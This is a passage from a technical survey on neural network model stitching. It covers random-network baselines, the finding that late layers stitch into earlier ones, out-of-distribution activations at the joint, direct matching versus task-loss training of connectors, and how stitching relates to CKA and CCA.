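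Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a score measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for random transformers were close to those for trained ones.

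Heap and colleagues compared several kinds of random network, including some with ordinary initial weights and others with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the networks with matched weights came closer to the trained model. Stitching controls have generally used ordinary initial weights, which may set the baseline too low. Random networks had relatively low explanation scores at the smallest model size, 70 million parameters, but the gap with trained models narrowed at larger sizes.

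In random transformers, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained transformers they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply pass on structure already in the text. In the same way, a random sender could succeed near the input of an image classifier by passing on structure already in the image.

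### What a failed control supports

When an untrained sender fails and a trained one succeeds, the connector must depend on something that training produced. But training produces several things at once, including separable classes, sensitivity to certain cues and a particular arrangement of the classes. An untrained sender lacks all of them, so its failure can't show which one the connector depends on.

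Smith and colleagues stitched clustered noise into trained classifiers. The noise has separable classes but no learned features, so it helps distinguish the effects of the two. Stitching succeeded with the noise at late cuts, where it fails with representations from untrained networks. Separable classes are therefore enough at those cuts, and a successful stitch there between two trained networks need not involve anything more.

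The pattern reverses at early cuts. Untrained senders get low penalties there, but clustered noise failed at the first two cuts of the ImageNet network. Successful stitching between two trained networks is therefore good evidence of shared learned features only at cuts where both baselines fail. Running both baselines on the same receiver would show whether it has any such cuts.

The control is also a failed stitch, which is weak evidence because training can miss a good connector. *Model Stitching* trained its connectors for only four passes through the data. Csiszárik and colleagues used 30, and got their most stable results when they started from the direct-matching solution. A connector from an untrained sender may need more training to reach its best score than one from a trained sender, so training both equally long could make the control look more reassuring than it is.

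Label accuracy also can't show whether the two networks agree about individual images within a class, whichever random network serves as the baseline. When the connector trains on correct labels, its loss does not depend on the receiver's own activations for the same image. Shuffling the sender's activations among the cat photographs would still leave each one paired with the label "cat", so every connector would have the same loss.

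### Holding more fixed

A stronger baseline would match the trained pair as closely as possible in everything except the similarity being tested. It would use the same images and a sender of the same width, since random features generally become more useful as their number grows. It would also use a connector from the same family, but researchers would tune the connector's training separately for the baseline.

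Class separability is harder to match. One could look for a sender that has learned unrelated cues but supports an equally accurate linear probe at the cut. It is simpler to keep the trained sender and train two connectors, one on the correct labels and one on labels permuted in a fixed way, so that every cat must be classified as "ship" and every ship as "frog". Both runs then have the same width, images, connector family and sender separability, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the stitch depends on the sender's classes being arranged like the receiver's.

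Smith and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they stitched a network to itself using shifted digit labels. At late cuts the shift made little difference to accuracy, so success there depended only on the classes being separable. Accuracy fell at early cuts, which shows that the connector could not freely reassign the classes. The receiver may still not have needed learned features from the sender, because early activations resemble the input image, and a 7 does not look like an 8. Testing this would require an untrained sender as a second baseline at those cuts.

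Swapping cats with dogs is probably easier than swapping cats with ships, so one would average over several swaps. The test should be most informative when there are far more classes than dimensions, as in language models, because an affine map then can't carry out most swaps.

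## Stitching between layers at different depths

Most of the experiments so far joined two networks at the same depth, so a good score could mean that corresponding layers represent similar things. Stitching layers from different depths tests this interpretation. Researchers generally expect early layers to be generic and late layers to be specific to the task. If stitching measures similarity, a layer should stitch well into its counterpart and badly into layers far from it.

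### The triangle

*Model Stitching*, by Adriano Hernandez, Rumen Dangovski, Peter Lu and Marin Soljačić, reports such a test on the 16 small ResNets described earlier, the largest of which is ResNet-18. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they put the accuracy for every pair of blocks in a grid, with one row per sender layer and one column per receiver layer.

The expected pattern was a diagonal, in which each sender layer has one best match in the receiver, every other receiver layer scores clearly lower, and different sender layers have different best matches.

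Instead they found a triangle. If the sender's cut comes after layer $i$ of $I$ and the receiver's after layer $j$ of $J$, accuracy was high whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

A layer halfway through the sender could replace the receiver's halfway layer or any layer before it, and the sender's last layer could replace any receiver layer. Accuracy was near 90% for all these pairings, about the same as for the intact networks. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, and ResNet-34, which has 16. It depended on relative depth rather than block number, so by the same rule block 4 of ResNet-18 can replace any block up to block 8 of ResNet-34.

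Two earlier studies could hardly have found this. Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers, which lie on the diagonal, where accuracy is high in both the expected and actual patterns. Csiszárik and colleagues tried different depths in an appendix, but only from the larger grid of an earlier layer to the smaller grid of a later one. They thought it questionable to enlarge a grid without additional information, so they left out stitches from late layers into early ones, where the triangle lies.

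### Class information or "hacking"

The first of two explanations that Hernandez and colleagues offer concerns what late layers still contain. They may keep most of the image's fine detail, contrary to the usual view, and so have everything an early receiver layer needs. Or they may discard everything except the class, in which case the triangle would be expected, because the connector only has to pass on the class.

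The second explanation is that the connector "hacks" the receiver by producing activations that differ from the ones the receiver normally gets but still lead to the right answer. These could be a generic set of salient features for each class, or something like an adversarial example (an input designed to produce a chosen output).

To test for hacking, they trained a second connector for each pair of layers by direct matching and measured the mean squared error between each connector's output and the receiver's own activations. The directly matched connector showed how low the error could go. They expected a task-trained connector that was hacking the receiver to have an error many orders of magnitude larger.

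The results, averaged within four groups of stitches, were inconclusive. Over all pairs of layers, the task-trained connector's average error was 1.7, 2.4, 2.8 and about 1,000 times that of the directly matched one. Over corresponding layers alone, the factors were 27, 5.7, 2.9 and about 320. Including distant layers therefore raised the factor in only one of the four groups, and a few very large values dominate some of the averages.

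Mean squared error is a poor test of hacking. It includes deviations that don't affect the receiver's output, so a connector can translate faithfully and still have a large error. A small error doesn't guarantee that the stitch works, either. The directly matched connectors came closer to the receiver's activations than the task-trained ones did, but their stitched networks had low accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data, compared with 4 for the task-trained connectors.

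Hernandez and colleagues also stitched intermediate layers into the receiver's input, so that the connector produced a viewable image. The only pattern they saw was that the images lost detail as the sender's layer got deeper. This fits the view that late layers discard detail, but late layers also have few spatial positions, so images made from them would look coarse anyway.

When the receiver's grid was larger than the sender's, the stitch copied each value into a square block of positions before applying a 1×1 convolution. In a ResNet-18, the last stage's grid is an eighth as wide and an eighth as high as the first stage's, so stitching the last stage into the first makes each value fill a block of 64 positions. The receiver's early activations would normally follow edges and textures within such a block, but the stitched activations are constant across it. The stitch therefore can't be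 reproducing the receiver's own early activations in any detail, yet it still reaches high accuracy.

The resizing does not cause the effect, though. Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet-18 whose layers all have the same grid size, and distant layers still stitched well. Distant layers also stitched well in vision transformers, which keep the same number of tokens throughout. One of these was trained on ImageNet, so the effect isn't limited to tasks with ten classes.

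Training on labels does not seem to be essential either. In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper on invariances, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained connectors, without labels, to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut and at the layers after it, up to the last one before the classifier. They concluded that the high similarity of distant layers is a property of the networks themselves rather than an artefact of training the connector on the task.

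### Can stitching identify a layer?

Balogh and Jelasity used two tests to check for the expected diagonal. The first, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares two networks with the same architecture but different initialisations. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. The second test compares a network with itself, and each layer should be most similar to itself. They regard passing this second test as the minimum requirement for any measure of similarity.

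The experiment compared all 8 residual blocks of ten ResNet-18 networks and all 12 blocks of ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Task-loss training was scored by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's. Direct matching was scored both this way and by the remaining distance between the activations. The experiment also tested linear CKA, PWCCA (which is based on correlated directions) and Procrustes distance (which is what remains after the best rotation). The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method picked the right layer.

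| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.50 | 8.33 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.17 | 18.33 |
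| Random choice | 12.50 | 8.33 | 12.50 | 8.33 |

The perfect scores within a single network are unsurprising, because a layer's CKA with itself is 1 by definition and its Procrustes distance from itself is 0. But this makes the failure of task-loss training more striking. Its connector starts from the direct-matching solution, which for a layer stitched to itself is the identity map, so it initially reproduces the intact network. After training on the task, some other layer still scores higher than the layer itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the receiver normally gets.

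A simpler reason may account for many of the errors. If a layer stitches almost perfectly into many others, their scores are nearly tied, and a handful of the 10,000 test images can decide which one comes first. Suppose the triangle were perfect, so that the $k$-th layer tied with exactly $k$ candidates and chance picked the winner. The right layer would win with probability $1/k$, and the average over $n$ layers would be

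$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is 34% for 8 layers and 26% for 12. Task-loss training scored 35% between ResNets and 24% within transformers.

Ties can't explain everything, because task-loss training did much better than this within a ResNet and much worse between transformers. But even CKA found the right layer only about a third of the time between the transformers, so their corresponding layers may not stand out clearly by any measure.

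If ties are the main cause, the scores are too close to their ceiling to distinguish a layer from distant ones, and the test does not show that the distant layers are more similar to that layer than it is to itself. This is still a serious defect in a measure of similarity, but a harder task or a stricter criterion of success might reduce it.

### Why late layers fit into early ones

When a network is stitched to itself, connecting a late layer to an earlier one repeats layers. For example, an image might go through the first seven blocks and then through blocks 3 to 8. Connecting an early layer to a later one skips layers, and the connector has to make up for them.

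Repeating layers is easy because the late layer has already separated the classes. The connector only has to move each class to a place where the receiver's remaining layers classify it correctly, as with the clusters of random noise that Smith and colleagues stitched into a digit classifier. Those layers then only need to keep the classes apart until the output.

Skipping layers is hard because a linear connector has to replace nonlinear layers. The extreme case is stitching an early layer into the last layer before the output. As shown earlier, stitching into that last layer measures how well a linear classifier can predict the labels from the sender. Bansal and colleagues point out that the classes are not very linearly separable in early layers, and that a linear probe would generally do much worse on an early layer than on a late one, even if the early layer came from a better network.

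An example with two coin flips shows both directions. Let the early representation be $x = (x_1, x_2)$, where each number is $+1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. The task is to tell whether the coins match. One more layer computes the late representation

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2),$$

and the output is "match" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. Two heads give $h = (2, 0)$, two tails give $(0, 2)$, and both mixed cases give $(0, 0)$.

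To stitch the late layer into the early one, take the affine connector

$$s(h) = (1 - h_2,\; h_1 - 1).$$

The connector sends $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $(0,2)$ to $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1)$. The late representation does not distinguish heads-tails from tails-heads, so the connector turns both into heads-tails. This does not recover the lost information, but the remaining layer still gives the right answer in all four cases because the answer is the same for both orders.

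In the other direction, an affine connector from $x$ to $h$ followed by the output rule is a linear classifier on the two flips, so it gets at most three of the four cases right. The stitch fails even though the early representation contains all the information in the late one and more.

The late-to-early connector in this example also produces only activations that the receiver would normally get as input. Stitching distant layers therefore does not require strange activations, though Balogh and Jelasity found that trained connectors usually produce them.

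This explanation implies that the triangle depends on the task. If early layers already allow a linear readout, as they may on an easy task, they should stitch into late layers too. A linear probe can classify handwritten digits accurately even from the early layers of an untrained network, so stitching accuracy between digit classifiers might be high for almost every pair of layers, with no triangle.

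### The theory points the other way

In the experiments, stitching worked from late layers to early ones but failed from early to late. The single-layer example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* seems to have the opposite asymmetry. The layer's input always stitches into its output, but Almudévar and Ortega expect the reverse stitch to fail.

The two are compatible because they assume different connectors. Write $Z_{\text{early}}$ and $Z_{\text{late}}$ for two layers of one network. The late layer is a function of the early one, so it can't add anything about the label:

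$$I(Y; Z_{\text{late}} \mid Z_{\text{early}}) = 0.$$

An unrestricted connector can therefore always stitch an early layer into a late one by computing what the skipped layers compute. But the experiments allow only affine connectors, and the skipped layers are not affine. With affine connectors, the relevant quantity is the usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_{\text{late}} \to Y \mid Z_{\text{early}})$, which can be large. In the coin example, it is almost the label's full one bit if the output assigns the right answer a probability close to 1.

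The reverse stitch can succeed because, as noted earlier, only a loss of information about the label matters.

Almudévar and Ortega also measured the asymmetry in 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained networks. The difference between the two directions was most often close to zero, but in many cases it was large. They attributed the large differences to information loss. But their connectors were linear maps and 1×1 convolutions, so many of the large differences may instead have come from connectors that could not compute what the skipped layers compute. The spread of the differences alone is not enough to distinguish these two causes.

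If linear recoverability decides which layers stitch, comparing linear probes should predict good places to cut. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *KLAS*. They built stitched networks to get a range of trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and needed to choose the cuts without trying every pair of blocks. They put a linear probe after each block of a small and a large vision transformer, then measured how far the class probabilities diverged between a probe on one network and a probe on the other. Choosing pairs by this measure recovered 88.9% of the cuts in a stitched network known to work well, compared with 33.3% for direct matching and 5.5% for CKA.

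The evidence is indirect. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tune their stitched networks, so the receiver can adapt to the connector. The cuts in their reference network also came from a rule of thumb, so they may not have been the best ones.

### Does each layer have one counterpart?

The triangle shows that a layer can stitch well into layers other than its counterpart. Whether this also rules out interpreting successful stitching as similarity depends on how one defines similarity.

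If two layers are similar when both contain the information needed for the task, the triangle is not an objection. The early and late layers of a good classifier both determine the label, and a late layer can replace an early one. A defender can add that similarity requires stitches to work in both directions. Taking the lower of the two scores, as Almudévar and Ortega do, would remove most of the triangle, because the stitch from early to late fails. This would leave roughly the diagonal that Hernandez and colleagues expected, but only because the connectors are weak. If the connectors could imitate the skipped layers, every layer of a good classifier would count as similar to every other.

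If similarity means containing the same information about the input, the triangle shows that successful stitching doesn't imply similarity. The late layer in the coin example has lost some information about the input, yet it replaces the early layer perfectly. In a real network, one would need separate evidence that the late layers have lost information, because the accuracy of the stitch can't show it.

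Bansal and colleagues found low penalties when they stitched two networks at the same layer. The triangle is consistent with this result but weakens it as evidence of a specific match between corresponding layers, if the sender's layer would have done as well in place of any earlier layer of the receiver. The failures on the other side of the diagonal are more informative. If a sender layer can replace the receiver's fourth block but not its sixth, it has made the classes about as easy to recover as the receiver has by its fourth block. The boundary between success and failure follows relative depth in networks of 8 and 16 blocks, which suggests that the longer network spreads the same progress over more layers.

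When similarity is measured without reference to a task, layers do match best at similar relative depths, at least in language models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares layers by whether the same texts are nearest neighbours in both. Texts had different neighbours in layers at different depths of one model, but similar neighbours in layers at about the same relative depth of different models, even models as different in size as Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. So layers that are interchangeable in a stitched classifier may still arrange their inputs quite differently.

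Even so, a layer may correspond to several layers in another network. To define alignment between networks of different lengths, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) compares each layer of the shorter network with a window of layers in the longer one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) estimated such windows for 42 ordered pairs of language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, its method predicts every layer of one model from an average of the other model's layers, with learned weights. The weights mostly fell on a band of neighbouring layers, and the band moved deeper as the predicted layer did.

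Replacing the learned weights with a single layer at the same relative depth made the predictions worse. Between models of comparable size, a score for retrieving the right activations fell from 0.83 to 0.73. This is only moderate evidence that a layer's content is spread over several layers of the other model, because averaging several layers could improve predictions just by reducing noise. The bands are also much narrower than the triangle. Sudakov and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce activations. A map from a late layer can't reproduce an early layer's activations if the late layer has discarded the detail, whereas a stitched classifier only has to predict the right class.

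## Whether the receiver gets activations it would normally see

A connector trained on task loss only has to make the receiver give the right labels, and it may do so with out-of-distribution activations. It does not have to translate the sender's activations into ones that the receiver's own early layers might have produced, although people often interpret a successful stitch that way. Hernandez and colleagues looked for out-of-distribution activations by measuring squared error, with inconclusive results. Balogh and Jelasity instead trained separate networks to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from unfamiliar ones.

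### A detector for each layer

The detector for a layer is a classifier that takes that layer's activations as input instead of images. Balogh and Jelasity first trained it to predict the correct class from the receiver's own activations on CIFAR-10. Like other classifiers, it computes one score per class, called a logit. From the logits $q_1, \ldots, q_C$ for an activation $a$, one can compute an energy:

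$$E(a) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{q_j(a)}.$$

The energy is very low when at least one logit is large, and higher when no class fits well.

They then fine-tuned the detector to widen this gap. For examples of unfamiliar activations, they ran images from a separate collection of 300,000 random pictures through the receiver's early layers. For a familiar activation $a$ and an unfamiliar one $a'$, the extra loss was

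$$\max(0,\, E(a) + 25)^2 + \max(0,\, -7 - E(a'))^2,$$

which is zero once the familiar activation has an energy below $-25$ and the unfamiliar one an energy above $-7$.

The test of a stitch compared the energies of the connector's outputs with those of the receiver's native activations. It used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen native activation. At 0.5, the energies don't help distinguish the two, and at 1, every connector output has a higher energy than every native activation.

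AUROC measures how reliably the detector separates the activations, not how much the difference matters to the receiver. Balogh and Jelasity used full-sized networks as detectors because detectors the size of the receiver's late layers classified activations well but were very poor at detecting unfamiliar activations in deep layers. A full-sized detector could therefore separate activations that the receiver's few remaining layers respond to in the same way. An AUROC of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee that the activations are normal, because the detectors were trained on activations from unusual images, not on activations distorted by a connector.

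### What the detectors found

Balogh and Jelasity tested stitches within and between networks, using ResNet-18s and small vision transformers. After task-loss training, the stitched networks' accuracy was mostly excellent, but most stitches had an AUROC close to 1. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. In the later layers of ResNets and in the transformers, even stitches between corresponding layers often produced out-of-distribution activations. The pattern persisted in the ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size, so resizing the activations doesn't explain it.

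Even when some layers were stitched to themselves and the connector started as the identity map, training moved it to a solution whose outputs the detector could distinguish from the original activations.

Task-loss training can move the connector away from the identity map because it minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already right. Adam, the optimiser used in the experiment, may add to the drift. It rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so the connector can keep changing when there is little loss left to reduce.

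Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the detector classified the connector's outputs as native. Success with direct matching is therefore better evidence of translation than success with task-loss training. Direct matching also pairs each sender activation with the receiver's activation for the same image, so it can't train the connector to turn a 7 into an 8, as training on shifted labels did. With an affine connector, it has an exact solution, which removes the risk that training gets stuck.

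The receiver can get normal-looking activations even when the two networks use different cues. Direct matching also succeeded in deep layers when Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network that relied on coloured pixels into one that did not. An activation can also look normal but be wrong for the image. In the coin example, the connector gave the receiver a normal activation for heads-tails when the coins had landed tails-heads.

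The detector results come only from CIFAR-10, and Balogh and Jelasity note that it is unclear how far the problem extends to other tasks and models. Their experiments already took more than a year and a half of computing time on a single graphics processor.

### Many activations for one label

A very small receiver shows why unfamiliar activations can give the right answer. Suppose its late layers get two numbers. On ordinary clips, $h_1$ is 1 for a wren and 0 for a robin, while $h_2$ is the brightness of the background, between 0 and 1. The late layers compute

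$$u = \max(0, h_1), \qquad v = \max(0, h_2 - 3), \qquad q = u + v - 0.5,$$

and the answer is "wren" if $q$ is positive. The probability of a wren is $1/(1+e^{-q})$. Since brightness never exceeds 1, the unit $v$ is always zero on ordinary clips.

In this example, the sender supplies a single number $z$, which is 1 for a wren and 0 for a robin. The table compares four affine connectors, assuming the two species are equally common and brightness is spread evenly and independently of species. Squared distance is the average squared distance between the connector's output and the receiver's own activation for the same clip.

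| Connector | Output | Wren becomes | Robin becomes | Cross-entropy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | $(z,\, 0.5)$ | $(1,\, 0.5)$ | $(0,\, 0.5)$ | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Shifted | $(z,\, -20)$ | $(1,\, -20)$ | $(0,\, -20)$ | 0.47 | 420 |
| Amplified | $(10z,\, 0.5)$ | $(10,\, 0.5)$ | $(0,\, 0.5)$ | 0.24 | 41 |
| Rerouted | $(0,\, 5z)$ | $(0,\, 5)$ | $(0,\, 0)$ | 0.34 | 11 |

All four classify every clip correctly. The matched connector is the one that direct matching would find. The amplified and rerouted connectors both have lower cross-entropy, so training on the task loss would favor either of them over the matched one. The activations that the receiver classifies as "wren" fill an unbounded region, and its native activations occupy only a small part of it. The task requires an affine map to send wrens into that region and robins outside it, but does not require the resulting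 activations to resemble native ones.

The shifted connector gives the receiver extremely unusual activations, but both units take exactly the same values as on ordinary clips. The rerouted connector gets "wren" through $v$, a unit that ordinary clips never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. They study interventions, in which researchers replace some of a network's activations to find out what those activations do. They consider a deviation harmless to many claims if it lies in what they call the behavioural null-space, the set of changes $\delta$ for which

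$$\psi(a + \delta) = \psi(a)$$

for every activation $a$ in a chosen set, where $\psi$ is the rest of the network. In the example, any decrease in brightness qualifies.

Distance from the native activations is a misleading measure of whether a connector makes the receiver work abnormally. The shifted connector is harmless, yet its output is much further from the native activations than that of the rerouted connector, which does make the receiver work abnormally. A detector trained on native activations could flag both. Balogh and Jelasity hypothesized that task-trained connectors "fool the receiver", but high separability alone can't show whether a connector uses a hidden pathway or merely changes something the receiver ignores.

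Experiments on language models support this distinction. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that the successes through hidden pathways tended to lie closer to normal activations than the other successes did. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

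Optimising an intervention for its effect on the output often made it use the planted pathways. In the pronoun task, when these pathways caused unusual activity in individual units, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100% of one trained method's successes. Task-loss training also optimises a map for its effect on the output, so it could plausibly find such pathways too.

It is less clear how often abnormal activations matter in unmodified networks. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on abnormal activity in individual units. For one restricted kind of intervention in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task. These rates don't transfer directly to stitching, which replaces a whole layer's activations rather than those at one position.

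Their own test holds units later in the network within their normal ranges for the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The strict version does this only to units that are almost never active for that answer. In the small receiver, the strict version would keep $v$ at zero for clips classified as wrens and would not constrain $u$. The matched, shifted and amplified connectors would still work, but with the rerouted one the receiver would classify every wren as a robin. Running the same test on Balogh and Jelasity's stitched networks would show more directly whether their receivers relied on activations they would not normally get. All versions of the test are less reliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

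### What direct matching gets wrong

Direct matching rejects the shifted connector even though the receiver processes its outputs normally. The same problem arises with ReLU. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (Guijt, Thierens and colleagues, 2025), which stitches networks trained on separate medical datasets, points out that differences between negative values disappear at the next ReLU. If the receiver's own activation is $-1$, the ReLU turns both it and a connector output of $-5$ into 0, but leaves an output of 3 unchanged. Direct matching penalises both outputs equally, because each is off by 4.

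Csiszárik and colleagues tested whether direct matching improves when errors on more important activations count more. They stitched Tiny-10, a small convolutional network, at points just before a ReLU. Giving errors more weight where the receiver's own activation was high improved accuracy significantly over ordinary least squares. Weighting errors by the output's sensitivity to each activation gave no consistent gain.

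They also tracked task-loss training that started from the direct-matching solution. As the cross-entropy fell, the connector's outputs fitted the receiver's activations less well. The fit could only get worse, since direct matching had already made it as good as possible. But performance improved along the way, so the closest affine imitation of the receiver's activations was not the most useful one.

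When the connector was restricted to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions, task-loss training clearly outperformed direct matching. Direct matching uses its few directions to reproduce as much of the variance as possible, whether or not the later layers depend on it. A poor result from direct matching is therefore weak evidence that the sender lacks information the receiver needs.

### Small errors at the joint

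Direct matching can also fail when its error looks negligible. Mai and colleagues stitched together two 24-layer models, DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. The task was to classify satellite photographs from the fMoW dataset into 62 categories, such as airfield or port, with 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images. Their standard connector, applied to each image patch separately, was a small two-layer network with a ReLU, which made it more powerful than the affine connectors in most earlier work.

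After direct matching, the connector's outputs were only about 0.001 from the receiver's own activations at the cut. The distance was much larger at the receiver's last layer, especially when the cut was early. This is consistent with the bound by Insulla and colleagues, since the late layers can multiply an error by as much as their Lipschitz constant. If each layer enlarged an error by a factor of 1.3, the error would grow about 320 times over the 22 layers after a cut at layer 2, but only 1.7 times over the two layers after a cut at layer 22.

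Distances at different depths are hard to compare, because activations may be larger in one layer than in another. A second training method gives a cleaner comparison. Final-feature matching trains the connector so that the receiver's final features, the activations just before any classifier, come out as they would in the intact receiver:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[\, \| (g_{>\ell} \circ s \circ f_{\le k})(x) - g(x) \|^2 \,\big].$$

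Here $g(x)$ stands for the receiver's final features. The method uses no labels. It penalises an error at the cut according to its effect on the final features, so it can ignore harmless deviations and correct small ones that later layers would amplify. Functional latent alignment, proposed by Athanasiadis and colleagues, extends the matching to the layers between the cut and the final features.

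Final-feature matching left about as small a distance at the cut as direct matching did, but at early cuts it left a much smaller distance at the last layer. Two connectors can therefore be almost equally close to the receiver's activations at the cut and still lead to quite different outputs, because the direction of the remaining error matters as well as its size.

### When training misses a good connector

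Mai and colleagues also trained connectors on the task loss from three starting points: random weights, the result of direct matching, and the result of final-feature matching. The table gives the percentage of satellite images that the stitched networks classified correctly.

| Sender into receiver | Starting point | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | Random | 25.1 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
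| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | Direct matching | 33.1 | 59.3 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | Final-feature matching | 51.7 | 61.1 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | Random | 38.7 | 58.3 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | Direct matching | 35.8 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | Final-feature matching | 53.8 | 61.9 | 72.2 |

A linear probe reaches 53.5% accuracy on the intact SigLIP2 and 46.7% on DINOv2. When DINOv2 is stitched into SigLIP2 at layer 2, accuracy is 28.4 points below SigLIP2's probe from a random start, but only 1.8 points below it after final-feature matching. Both runs use the same networks, cut and kind of connector. Someone who saw only the first run would have concluded that the early layers of the two models are incompatible.

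Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. With an early cut, the error signal has to pass back through many frozen layers to reach the connector, the only part that can change, and random initialisation starts the connector in a bad position. But their other results suggest that a bad start isn't the whole explanation. With direct matching alone and a linear probe on the final features, the stitched network reached 49.4% accuracy at layer 2, but further training on the task loss reduced this to 33.1%. After final-feature matching, accuracy was 51.4% before task-loss training and 51.7% afterwards.

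Overfitting could also have caused the drop from 49.4% to 33.1%, since a flexible connector can learn accidental features of the 14,260 training images. We can't tell overfitting from poor optimisation using test accuracy alone, but accuracy on the training images could help separate them. In either case, there was a connector that would have done much better than the one found by training.

This weakens one use Balogh and Jelasity still see for task-loss training, which is providing evidence that two networks are not functionally similar. They started their connectors from direct matching, but in the larger models this did not prevent a misleading failure. A failed stitch is stronger evidence if the connector fails from several starting points and with several training objectives.

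The choice of connector also matters. When Mai and colleagues used a linear connector from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2, accuracy was only 26.1%, although it reached 50.3% in the opposite direction. The 51.7% result therefore doesn't show that a linear map can align the two models' early layers. Perhaps no linear map works well from DINOv2 into SigLIP2, or perhaps training again failed to find one.

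High scores also need careful interpretation, because a connector can learn the task in addition to translating between representations. At layer 22, DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP2 reached 71.8%, 18 points above SigLIP2's linear probe. But when Mai and colleagues used the same kind of connector to stitch each model to itself, SigLIP2 reached 68.9% and DINOv2 reached 69.9%. Most of the gain over the probe therefore came from adapting general-purpose features to satellite images, and only two or three points could have come from combining the two models.

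## Where stitching disagrees with CKA and CCA

One can also compare two layers without joining them or training anything, by running the same inputs through both networks and computing a similarity index from the activations. CKA and CCA are the best-known indices, and they often disagree with stitching and with each other.

### What the indices compute

Let $A$ and $B$ hold the two layers' activations for the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear CKA as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019):

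$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The $n \times n$ matrices $AA^{\top}$ and $BB^{\top}$ contain the inner products of every pair of inputs in the first and second layers, respectively. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the two layers' inner products match for every pair of inputs, up to a common factor, and 0 when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

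CCA finds a weighted sum of the first layer's units and a weighted sum of the second layer's units whose correlation, $\rho_1$, is as high as possible. It repeats this with sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones until there is one correlation for each of the $p$ units in the narrower layer. The mean of the $\rho_i^2$ is a common summary.

Applying an invertible linear map to either layer leaves CCA unchanged, because the same weighted sums are still available. Ari Morcos, Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio argue in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) that this invariance suits neural networks, since the next layer usually applies an affine map. CKA stays the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, so stretching one direction more than the others changes it.

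Kornblith and colleagues considered CCA's invariance a flaw. If both layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, weighted sums of each layer's units can usually produce any pattern across the inputs, so every CCA correlation is 1 however different the layers are.

The two indices are closely related. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the unit eigenvectors and nonzero eigenvalues of $AA^{\top}$, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be those of $BB^{\top}$. If neither layer has redundant units,

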